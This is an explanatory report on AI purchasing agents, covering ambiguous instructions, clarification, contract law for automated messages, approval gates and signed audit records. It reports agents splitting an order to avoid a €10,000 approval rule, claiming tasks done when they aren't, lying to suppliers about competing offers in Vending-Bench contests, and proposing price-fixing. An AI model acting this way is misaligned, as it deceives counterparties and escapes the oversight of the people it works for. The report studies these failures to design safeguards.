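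Ji and colleagues tested older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. More recent models do better if their tools reveal the ambiguity. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests that matched two records, such as cancelling a flight reservation in a particular name. When the search showed one match but reported a total of two, 36 earlier models acted in 54 percent of runs on average, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, these three newer models acted in 93 to 100 percent of runs.

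A catalogue tool could give the agent a similar sign by returning "5 of 40 suppliers; 35 have fewer than 500 reviews". Zhao and colleagues tested records with identical descriptions, not vague standards, so their results don't show whether this message would lead the newest models to recheck their own filter. It would at least record the exclusion in the log, where a person could notice it.

### Approving the interpretation before the search

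The manager can approve a structured reading before the agent contacts anyone. The agent fills in a short form that separates what the manager stated from what the agent assumed:

| Field | Agent's reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 60 desk chairs | Manager's message |
| Price | Up to €215 each | Assumption |
| Delivery | All 60 within three weeks | Assumption |
| Reliability | At least 500 online reviews, which leaves 5 of 40 suppliers | Assumption |
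| Approval | Required before the first order, since the total will exceed €10,000 | Purchasing rules |

The number of remaining suppliers matters because a manager who doesn't see it may accept a minimum of 500 reviews as sensible without realizing that it removes seven suppliers in eight. The agent can find this number with a trial search, which doesn't commit the company to anything. With the form, the manager also reviews three assumptions instead of 30 tool calls, which should reduce approval fatigue.

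Once the manager has approved the form, the harness can check later calls against it and, for example, reject a quote with a five-week delivery time. This matters because an agent may not follow its own reading of an instruction. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) points out that an agent can understand the required steps and still carry them out wrongly, or report that it has finished when it hasn't. It proposes a harness in which the agent suggests actions but an explicit specification determines what counts as done. For the chairs, the approval field would stop call 29.

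A company can also limit what an agent may do on the basis of an assumption. In the shopping system of *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a second, cheaper model receives only the shopper's main concern and the product information, and checks whether there is positive evidence that the product meets that concern. If there isn't enough, the harness lets the agent ask for confirmation but not buy. Five hundred consumer reviews would be weak evidence that a supplier can deliver 60 chairs to an office on time, so such a system should stop before placing the order.

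Experiments support approving a reading only indirectly. In AM-Bench, average success was about 20 percent across the six unclear versions and 76.5 percent with full instructions. That gap is roughly the most that a perfect correction could add. A manager can easily correct a line on the form but may not notice one that is missing, for example if the agent never considered what "decent" means. Planning first may help agents find such omissions. When Pu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on office tasks, the version that had to write a plan before acting asked the user the most questions.

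### Searching the records, asking or carrying on

An agent can fill some gaps in its instructions from the company's files, without asking the manager. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model the choice between searching and asking mathematically, with purchasing as the running example. Several agents each handle one purchase for the same manager, and each lacks a fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search earlier orders or do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, such as calculating prices with delivery included. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while it waits. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Delays, searches, questions and answers all have costs, and the aim is to minimize the expected total.

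Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the fact, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, there are two possible explanations. Either the records lack the fact, which has probability 1 − *p*, or they contain it and every search missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next search succeeds is

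*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, this chance is 0.30 for the first search, 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two. Each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer.

An agent that has finished its other work and already sent its question should keep searching while the manager is unavailable if

*q*(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

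Here *c* is the cost of a search, *η* the cost of the manager's time to answer, *w* the cost of one period's delay, and *a* the probability that the manager is available in any period. A successful search saves the manager's time and an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *w* and *η* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the term in brackets equals 3, so a search is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds about 0.033. The agent should therefore stop after five failures, when the chance has fallen to 0.022.

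Whether the agent should ask before searching depends on the cost of interrupting the manager. In the same example, it should ask immediately if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if an interruption costs 8.

In Wang and colleagues' model, it can be better for an agent with other work to do to ask its question sooner, because the manager can answer while the agent does that work, such as calculating delivery costs. If the agent has nothing else to do, it should often check the earlier orders first. In one example, adding a single unit of other work raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. A company therefore shouldn't judge agents only by how seldom they ask.

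Which question the manager should answer first also depends on what else is in the queue. In Wang and colleagues' example, purchase A is urgent but the answer its agent needs is probably on file, while purchase B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't on file. With only these two, the manager should answer A first. If a third purchase arrives whose answer only the manager knows, B should go first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for the new question.

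Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much the two purchases in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible. It cost 18 to 31 percent less on average than three simple rules, one of which was to search once and then ask.

They also tried the policy with agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which handled purchases in groups of four. Each agent had four suppliers to choose from and had to find the cheapest one that could meet an unstated delivery limit. A search of the records returned six documents, some of which were outdated drafts or requirements for other purchases. All 640 supplier choices were correct, so the policies differed only in cost. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the new policy cost 11.2 percent less than one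 that ignored the queue for the manager, though the saving varied widely across the ten groups. When the manager was always available, coordinating the questions saved little or nothing.

The model assumes that an agent knows which fact it lacks, that it never acts on a guess, and that every answer or record it finds is correct. The chair run breaks the first two assumptions, because the agent didn't treat the meaning of "reliable" as a missing fact and acted on a guess. The third could also fail if last year's delivery limit applied to a less urgent order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents can guess in practice and that records can be outdated.

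An agent must be able to recognise a gap in its instructions before it can choose between searching and asking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a shopping agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. The manager may not care which shade of grey the chairs are, but would probably care if a manufacturer with decades of punctual deliveries was excluded.

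### Why current agents' questions leave most violations in place

Agents in AM-Bench seldom asked about constraints. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task:

estimated result = (1 − *C*) × observed result + *C* × result with full instructions

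When an instruction leaves out the goal, the estimated success rate is 12.5 percent if the agent doesn't ask a question and 36.6 percent if it does. When the constraints are unclear, compliance rises only from about 26 to 30 percent if the agent asks, so roughly 70 percent of runs would still break a rule.

In the runs with missing constraints where an agent asked a question, full instructions would raise success from zero to an estimated 64.8 percent. However, agents asked in only 4.9 percent of the runs with missing constraints, so the gain across all of those runs would be about 3 percentage points. Agents probably ask so rarely because a forbidden action works normally if nobody has mentioned the ban, whereas an agent notices a missing file name when it tries to open the file.

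The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that an answer supplies everything missing from the instruction and because it ignores any violation before the question. But it covers only the questions that agents asked in these four harnesses, and how often they asked varied widely by harness. Agents asked in 26.6 percent of unclear runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. A harness that prompts agents to ask about permissions might do better than any of them.

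Pu and colleagues let agents ask a simulated user questions. On one set of 100 tasks with missing information, this raised the share that Claude Opus 4.5 solved at least once in three attempts from 47 to 78 percent. They also varied the information Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about the user. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the user was waiting to help, but only 124 when the user was a busy executive, and asking helped it less in the second case. The phrase "as soon as possible" in the manager's message could discourage questions in the same way.

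More questions don't necessarily improve results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small model that asked questions on behalf of the customer-service agent in τ-bench. Before training, the model stepped in 4.2 times per task, and the success rate fell from 15.4 to 14.9 percent. After being rewarded in training for questions that revealed the customer's goal, it stepped in 1.3 times per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8 percent.

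A good question names the choice to be made. In the tests in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), the simulated shopper gives only the facts that the agent explicitly requests, and a busy manager may do much the same. The manager might answer "no" to "Anything else I should know?", but "Should I exclude suppliers with fewer than 500 reviews?" would make them consider the filter.

A company shouldn't depend on agents' questions to clarify standing rules. The approval limit and the ban on revealing budgets are the same for every purchase, so the company can write them down once, give them to every agent and enforce them in the harness. Agents can then focus their questions on what changes from one purchase to the next.

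### When the buyer had no settled intention

Suppose the agent asks what "reliable" means and the manager has never thought about it. The manager might invent a criterion or tell the agent to use its judgement. If the chairs then arrive three weeks late, the manager may insist that any sensible buyer would have checked the supplier's delivery record. That would be unfair hindsight, since nobody knew about the delay when the agent chose. The more basic problem is that the company can't check the agent's interpretation against what the manager meant, because the manager had nothing specific in mind.

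AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench avoid this problem by fixing the intended result in advance, so there is a right answer even when an agent fails to guess it.

Economists and legal scholars have long studied a similar problem, which they call incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what to do in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objectives people give AI systems to contracts, and notes that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. People fill the gaps using structures outside the contract, such as law and social norms. The paper proposes research on AI systems that can do the same.

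This suggests a test based on what a competent buyer would have understood from the message at the time, regardless of what the manager had in mind. They would probably check suppliers' delivery records, warranties and ability to supply 60 chairs. Consumer reviews would be a poor substitute for those checks, even if the chairs arrived on time. But competent buyers may disagree about how long a delivery record should be, and trade custom won't always settle the question.

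Where custom gives no answer, someone needs the authority to decide. Economists call the right to decide what a contract leaves open "residual control". *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the idea to disputes over whether online platforms may block AI agents that act through their users' accounts. Users and developers may invest too little in making agents work well if platforms can always block them, but agents may impose costs on everyone else if users have an unconditional right to employ them. As a compromise, the paper proposes protecting agents that meet verifiable requirements.

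A company faces a similar trade-off in deciding whose reading of an ambiguous instruction stands. If the manager can reject any reading after the fact, the people who run the agent will have it ask about everything. If the agent's reading always stands, they have little reason to improve how it reads instructions. A workable compromise is to let the agent's reading stand if the agent disclosed it before ordering and the manager had a fair chance to change it.

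Zhao and colleagues propose a similar standard for any agent action. The agent must confirm each claim the action relies on from what it has seen, get the answer from the user, or disclose the claim while the user can still undo the action. They cite an American restatement of agency law under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" ordinarily has no authority to act. If the manager has no view on reliability, the agent can't find one in the records or by asking, so it has to disclose its own criterion. The harness should require this disclosure, because agents may not volunteer it. In a test with reversible actions, 12 earlier models acted even though the search had reported a second matching record, and 11 of them told the user about that record in at most half of those runs.

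On this view, the manager's approval of a reading is a new decision, not evidence of an earlier wish. *Law Informs Code* (2022) makes the related point that contracts help people clarify and commit to shared goals, even though no contract can cover everything. If the manager approves "three years of on-time deliveries to offices", the company can judge the agent by that criterion, whatever the manager meant in the original message. The manager may later regret the criterion and change it for the next purchase, but the agent was right to follow it.

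A manager with no opinion may also accept "at least 500 reviews" simply because the form already has it filled in, and would then share responsibility for a filter the agent invented. The agent could reduce this risk by offering two or three criteria and showing how many suppliers each would leave.

Buyers form some preferences only when they have something to react to. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tests shopping agents in a setting where each question uses up some of the shopper's patience and each refused purchase uses up twice as much. One of its prompts tells the agent that showing a product can be as informative as asking a question, because the shopper will say what is wrong with it. For the chairs, the agent could order one sample for about €200 for the manager to try. This would take a few days and could show whether the chair is decent, but not whether the supplier can deliver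 another 59 on time.

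## When do dealings with suppliers bind the buyer?

Ordering one sample chair is a step towards a decision for the manager, but a complete sale for the supplier. Similarly, the email sent in call 18 is one of 30 steps in the agent's log, but the supplier can act on it as soon as it arrives.

An act is a commitment if it binds the buyer or if the buyer can't cheaply undo it. Orders are the obvious example, but a single sentence in an email can also be one:

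| Sentence in an email to a supplier | What the supplier may do | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| "What would you charge for 60 of these chairs?" | Send a quote | There is nothing to undo |
| "We can spend €200 a chair." | Quote €200 for a chair it would have sold for €180 | No |
| "Another company has offered us €185." (untrue) | Cut its price | It can admit the lie, but the supplier may stop trusting it |
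| "Yes, please go ahead." (in reply to a quote) | Treat the quote as accepted and ship the chairs | Usually only if the supplier agrees |

The last sentence can create a contract even though the agent hasn't used its ordering tool. If the harness holds only calls to that tool for approval, the manager never gets to approve the purchase.

### Who answers for an automated message?

The basic US rule comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute under which a machine's actions bind the person who uses it, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. The commissioners reasoned that the machine's program is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. According to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York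 has adopted the Act. Under the Massachusetts version, Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or what terms they agreed.

The Act leaves other law to decide whose message a particular email is. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addresses this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide that the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. Without one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Judges can consider who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual action and can't disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected.

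An optional article limits this rule. The supplier may not rely on an action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. If the agent asked for a quote on 60 chairs and then ordered 600, the company would have a good argument that it isn't bound, because the supplier has the earlier email and should suspect a mistake. The argument would be poor for the split order, because the supplier received two ordinary orders for 30 chairs each and had no reason to know about the €10,000 rule. The company would probably owe the full €12,000.

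Courts reach similar results for human representatives through the doctrine of apparent authority. If a company's own conduct leads the other party reasonably to believe that a representative has permission to make a deal, the company must honour it even if the representative had no such permission. For example, a purchasing clerk with a company email address and a history of paid orders can bind an employer despite an undisclosed spending limit. The rule on ambiguous instructions that Zhao and colleagues cite concerns actual authority, the permission the buyer gave. An agent could exceed that permission and still oblige the company to pay.

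This doctrine is awkward to apply to software because it presupposes a representative separate from the company, while both the American commissioners and UNCITRAL regard the system as a tool. A court might instead treat the agent's email as the company's own. UNCITRAL does not intend its attribution rule to displace agency law, so both arguments remain available, and they usually produce the same result for the supplier who has shipped the chairs.

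### When the agent chooses its own words

The American commissioners had simpler machines in mind. In one of their examples, a carmaker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer when preset conditions are met. A programmer has decided in advance what the order can contain. But the commissioners also foresaw programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

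A language model can write a sentence that nobody at the company anticipated. If a supplier offers 60 chairs at €200 and the agent replies "That works for us", the reply could be an acceptance or an expression of interest. Courts ordinarily ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words, but here the reader may also be an AI agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that two organisations' agents can use a word such as "authorised" in different senses without either noticing.

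False statements are harder to deal with because some legal claims depend on what the speaker knew or intended. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for inferring a company's state of mind from its system's design and the circumstances in which the company put it into operation, but they decided to leave the matter to judges. However, their Model Law says that a company generally can't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system.

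The definition of an unexpected outcome is also unsettled. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) find no common definition and offer businesses three in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft for the European Law Institute. An action could be unexpected if it falls outside the limits in the contract, if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, or if it deviates from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract.

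Suppose the chair company's contract with the supplier caps each order at €10,000, while the agent's own settings require approval for any purchase above that amount. Both €6,000 orders are normal under the contract. If they were judged by the agent's settings instead, the second would be unexpected because it brings the total to €12,000, and the supplier would bear the risk of a rule it may never have seen. Under the reasonable expectation test, the supplier could point out that buyers have always split orders.

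The draft also contains four options for what happens next. Under one, the company is bound by an unexpected action unless it promptly notifies the supplier. A company that reviewed its agent's orders once a month could lose the right to object before it discovered the problem.

### Misleading suppliers for profit

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has observed agents making false claims to suppliers. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the test measures whether the agent can stay coherent and run the business profitably, and the score is an average over five runs. In a competitive version, several models run rival machines and can email one another.

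Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which Andon Labs published at the end of July 2026. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that it falsely told suppliers it had better offers elsewhere. The Japanese site TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that it also broke 11 agreements, compared with 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3. Those agreements were with competitors, so the counts don't measure how often an agent would lie to a supplier.

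A check of the final order would count such a lie as good work. If the supplier matched the invented €185 offer, the company would save €900 on 60 chairs, and the order would show only a low price.

Newer models have not been consistently more honest in these tests. Andon Labs' post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely given up the deceptive negotiating of earlier models, but that Claude Fable 5 resumed it and told a supplier about a cheaper distributor that did not exist. A company that upgrades its agent's model would have to test again whether the agent's emails to suppliers are honest.

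An agent can also get a good result without deception. dataqbs' *Reality the final eval* (2026), a summary of an interview with Andon Labs, describes an earlier contest in which Claude Opus 4.7 deceived suppliers and customers, but GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics.

Vending-Bench may exaggerate how much an agent can earn by bluffing. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Commerce Bench* that language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench, and that their replies vary between runs and can be manipulated. In their own test, fixed rules decide each supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. About a quarter of the suppliers become fraudulent.

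GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of the 18 models in this test, turning 100,000 yuan into an average of 1,431,425, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but made only a middling profit. A company that chose a model by profit alone could get one that pays suppliers for goods they never deliver.

Anthropic's own tests were more favourable. TechFeed notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two results are compatible because a standard safety audit and a year of competitive trading put different pressures on a model. The models in the July contest reportedly knew they were in a simulation, and might behave better with real suppliers. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models distinguish tests from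 real business as reliably as people distinguish video games from real life.

### Authorised deals that lose money

An agent can also hurt the buyer by accepting a bad deal it has permission to make. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 negotiations between models over the quantity and payment in a supply contract. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller did. The prompts contained the formulas for each side's profit, so the agents could have worked out whether a contract would lose money.

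The weakest group of models accepted contracts that caused a loss for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the flagship models. The experiment had no approval layers or cost checks, so these rates are for the models alone. A rule that automatically approves any order below €10,000 would let a loss-making €8,000 contract through. The study recommends an automatic profit check for weaker models, which for the chairs could mean comparing the price with recent purchases.

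The instructions also affected the price. Each prompt told the agent how patient to be, meaning how much to mind a delay, and both sides knew this. The experiment's design could explain part of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that part. The manager's phrase "as soon as possible" may similarly weaken the agent's bargaining position, especially if the agent repeats it to the supplier.

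### Placing the check at the commitment

A company can let the agent search freely, intervening only when the agent is about to bind the buyer. One way to do this is with the draft setting that Yu and colleagues tested with customers.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) places human review at the "commitment boundary". In its procurement example, a supplier proposes an exclusive multi-year contract, which the agent may not agree to alone. The harness holds the contract and shows the procurement director its terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the review. The director can approve, reject or change the contract. Routine reorders go ahead without review.

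Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 50 times on each of three scenarios, including this one. Their results show that software can stop an action at the boundary, but because a script approved every request, they do not show that a director would make a good decision there.

This gate will work on the chairs only if emails cannot bypass it. The company could tell suppliers in advance that only a numbered purchase order binds it and that emails from its agent are enquiries. A supplier who has agreed to that procedure would find it much harder to argue that "That works for us" was an acceptance. The harness could also hold any email that appears to accept an offer, though it would need a language model to recognise such emails.

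Reid and colleagues propose that both sides' agents restate the terms in a fixed format before closing the deal. If one agent wrote "60 chairs delivered" and the other wrote "60 chairs, delivery extra", the difference would appear before either company was bound. They also suggest a clearance period, during which either side can still withdraw. Consumers in the European Union usually have a right to cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but a business generally has to negotiate one, and the supplier may charge for it or delay shipping.

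### How long an approval can take

An approval that arrives too late is useless. Besanson therefore compares the time a person needs with an action's "reversibility window", the period in which the company could undo the action without growing costs. The average wait before a person looks at a request is

average wait = *P* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

Here *λ* is the number of requests per hour, *c* the number of approvers, *μ* the number of requests each approver can decide per hour, and *P* the probability that a new request has to wait at all. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random. If a manager needs five minutes per request on average, *μ* is 12:

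| Requests per hour | Managers | Average wait before a manager looks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 11 | 1 | 55 minutes |
| 9 | 2 | Less than 1 minute |

The wait rises steeply as the manager approaches full capacity. If a company lowers its approval limit from €10,000 to €5,000 without adding approvers, every approval might take much longer, including those for large orders.

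Besanson gives the example of a rule for purchase orders of €50,000 or more. The harness holds the order and sends it to a group of procurement managers. If nobody decides within 600 seconds, the harness refuses the order, because allowing it would make the rule ineffective whenever the managers were busy. If a manager changes the order, the harness checks the new version before sending it, since the change could break another rule.

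A company should set the limit by its slow approvals rather than its average ones. With six requests an hour and one manager, the average wait is half of the 600-second limit, but the manager also needs time to decide. In the same model, about 37 percent of requests would take more than 600 seconds from arrival to decision.

The reversibility window also suits an order the agent has already placed better than one the harness is holding, because a held order leaves nothing to undo. For the chairs, the relevant deadline would be when the supplier's quote expires. If the quote is valid for a week, refusing the order after ten minutes would protect nobody, and the agent would have to ask again. But if the quote expires at noon and the manager is away, the company could lose the chairs because of a refusal. Although that would be a loss, it is often better than an unapproved purchase.

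### A limit that changed during the negotiation

Even a correct approval can go out of date. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, then closes a deal above the new limit.

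Suppose the price was $15,000:

| Moment | Limit in the permission system | Limit the agent relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation begins | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Buyer corrects the mistake | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Agent agrees to pay $15,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

In the example, the seller's agent had no way of knowing about the correction, and the seller may already have set the hardware aside. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. UNCITRAL's optional article would probably not help, because the seller had no reason to think the buyer did not expect a $15,000 deal.

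Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after a delay. A fresh check at the close would have found that $15,000 exceeded the $10,000 limit and stopped the deal. The harness should check the limit and send the acceptance in a single operation, because the limit could otherwise change between the two steps.

They also suggest that the agent ask the buyer to confirm the final deal, which protects against a wrong limit in the system. The fresh check works only because the buyer had already corrected the limit. Otherwise, the software would have compared the $15,000 price with the old $20,000 limit and approved the deal. A person asked to confirm a $15,000 purchase might have noticed that it was too much.

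### Harm before the order

A check when the order is placed cannot protect information a supplier has already learned, such as the €200 budget. Reid and colleagues treat sharing data as irreversible, as they do purchases, because the sender cannot control what the other organisation does with it.

The manager may also approve a price without knowing how the agent obtained it. An approval screen that lists the supplier, the total and three quotes would not show that the agent had invented a competing offer. Some conduct can be unlawful even without a purchase. In German law, for example, a company can owe damages for misleading the other side in negotiations even if they never sign a contract. In the vending contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors. A real company that did this could have faced action from competition authorities even before it sold any drinks.

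Luo and Leon-Garcia therefore add a separate check on outgoing messages. A purchasing agent needs confidential facts to negotiate well, so instead of limiting its access to them, the harness examines each message for restricted information, checks who will receive it, and distinguishes exploratory talk from a binding promise. It would block or edit an email revealing that the buyer has almost run out of a component, because a supplier could use that to demand more. It would detect an invented €185 offer only if it could compare the claim with the quotes on file.

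The company can keep some facts confidential without relying on the agent's discretion. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work with placeholders while separate software holds the real values and inserts only those the recipient may see. For the chairs, the harness could remove the €200 budget from the manager's message, compare each quote with it, and show the agent only whether the quote is within budget. The agent then could not write the figure in an email. A supplier could still estimate it by lowering its quote a few euros at a time until the agent accepted.

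## What records make an order auditable afterwards?

When someone disputes an order weeks later, the company has only records to rely on, and accurate records may not be enough. Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge, but none of these records links the charge to the instruction.

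### Linking three companies' records

The shop accepted the order because it checked a different permission. The user may have let the agent use the shop account weeks earlier, and the digital token issued then still works at the checkout. The ban on buying applied only to this task, and the agent provider never sent it to the shop.

Luitel lists five conditions for evidence that spans all three companies:

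| Condition | How it would work for the shirt |
|---|---|
| A verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task | The agent provider signs a record that names all three |
| Limits specific to the task | Search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, pass no spending power to another agent |
| A verifiable link across the whole transaction | The same random task reference appears in all three companies' records |
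| A check before each action | The shop compares the purchase with the signed limits and refuses it |
| Records that reveal later changes | Each company keeps a log that nobody can alter unnoticed |

The task reference contains no name or account number, but even a random number can link a person's activity across services. Luitel therefore suggests that the reference expire quickly and be visible only to the companies involved.

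With all five in place, the user would get a receipt showing that the agent had tried to check out and the shop had blocked it. A supplier can't enforce a limit it hasn't received, so the same arrangement would catch the split chair order only if the signed limits included the company's approval rule.

### Google's protocol for signed purchases

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, and that Mastercard has contributed a framework called Verifiable Intent. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardises how companies define and communicate a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how they represent and verify that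 consent as evidence.

The current version of AP2 has two kinds of signed document, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one particular basket or amount. The first version had separate mandates for intent, cart and payment, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes, so older accounts of AP2 use different names.

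If the manager wanted the agent to buy the chairs unattended, the documents could look like this:

| Document | Signed by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Manager | 60 chairs, from a list of acceptable models and sellers |
| Open Payment Mandate | Manager | At most €12,900 in total |
| Checkout | Supplier | 60 chairs of one model at €200 each |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Agent | Agreement to that basket |
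| Closed Payment Mandate | Agent | €12,000 to that supplier |
| Receipts | Supplier and payment processor | Acceptance or refusal |

The agent drafts the open mandates and must first tell the manager what it expects to buy. The manager then approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model. The open mandates also name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them. Before accepting the order, the supplier checks the basket against the conditions on goods, and the payment companies check the amount against the conditions on money. A manager who is present for the purchase can sign the closed mandates directly, without open ones.

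Hashes link the documents. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the supplier's signed basket, so nobody can attach the €12,000 payment to different goods. The closed mandates also contain hashes of the open ones, and each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers. In a dispute, an auditor recomputes the hashes and checks that they match.

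AP2 would probably have stopped the split order. Its quantity condition requires the full number of items in one basket, and the current version doesn't let an agent spread one open Checkout Mandate over several baskets. If the manager had signed for 60 chairs, the supplier would have had to refuse an order for 30. The agent could have asked for two mandates of 30 chairs each, but then the manager would have seen the split. An open mandate would still not satisfy the company's approval rule, because it leaves the supplier and the price undecided, but a closed mandate with the manager's own signature would satisfy it.

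### What the signatures cannot prove

The signed evidence begins after the agent has decided what the user wants. The specification treats how the agent decides this as "outside of the scope". AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the fields of both mandates, and none holds the user's original words. The standard conditions cover details such as product numbers, sellers, amounts and dates.

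A mandate for the chairs might therefore list models from five suppliers, all with at least 500 reviews. The manager's signature would prove that the manager had approved this list, but the mandate would not mention the other 35 suppliers. Developers can add new kinds of condition only if they specify exactly how software should evaluate them, so they could add "at least 500 reviews" but not "reliable". Once the manager has signed, the supplier enforces the agent's reading of the message, good or bad.

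The signed mandates, which the documentation describes as proof of intent, are better evidence of what the user approved, and how good that evidence is depends on who signs. In one arrangement AP2 allows, the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf after obtaining consent, so the seller has to trust the provider's account of that consent. The security section is more modest. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and aims to limit the damage by requiring even a badly chosen product to meet the signed conditions.

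AP2 also leaves others to resolve disputes, and good evidence doesn't guarantee a refund. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that US rules on consumers' electronic transfers presume a payment to be authorised once the consumer has given an agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. So the shirt buyer's record of the instruction might be more useful against the agent's provider than against the bank.

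The standards are still changing. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is developing its own way to share what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

### Evidence for a single order

Signed mandates record an agreement between companies. An auditor also needs to know what happened inside the buyer's own system, and Koch and Wellbrock propose a "minimum action-evidence bundle" for this purpose. It has seven elements, which the company would store for every action with significant effects outside the system. For call 30, the second half of the chair purchase, the bundle might contain:

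| Element | Entry for call 30 |
|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Purchasing agent, acting for the manager, allowed to place orders up to €10,000 |
| Rule and decision | Approval rule, version 3: hold any order above €10,000. Verdict: allow |
| State before the action | Supplier register, version 212; no approval on file; one earlier order for 30 chairs at €6,000 |
| Proposed action | Order 30 chairs at €200 each from supplier 4471 |
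| Result of the check | Passed automatically, with no change and no exception |
| Outside reference | Purchase order number 1182 |
| Link to the run | Run 317, call 30, in a signed log |

The third element exposes the split. Without it, the entry shows a correct verdict on a €6,000 order. Koch and Wellbrock suggest that a company can record the state as a hash or version number, provided it also keeps the state itself, because a hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recreate a lost one.

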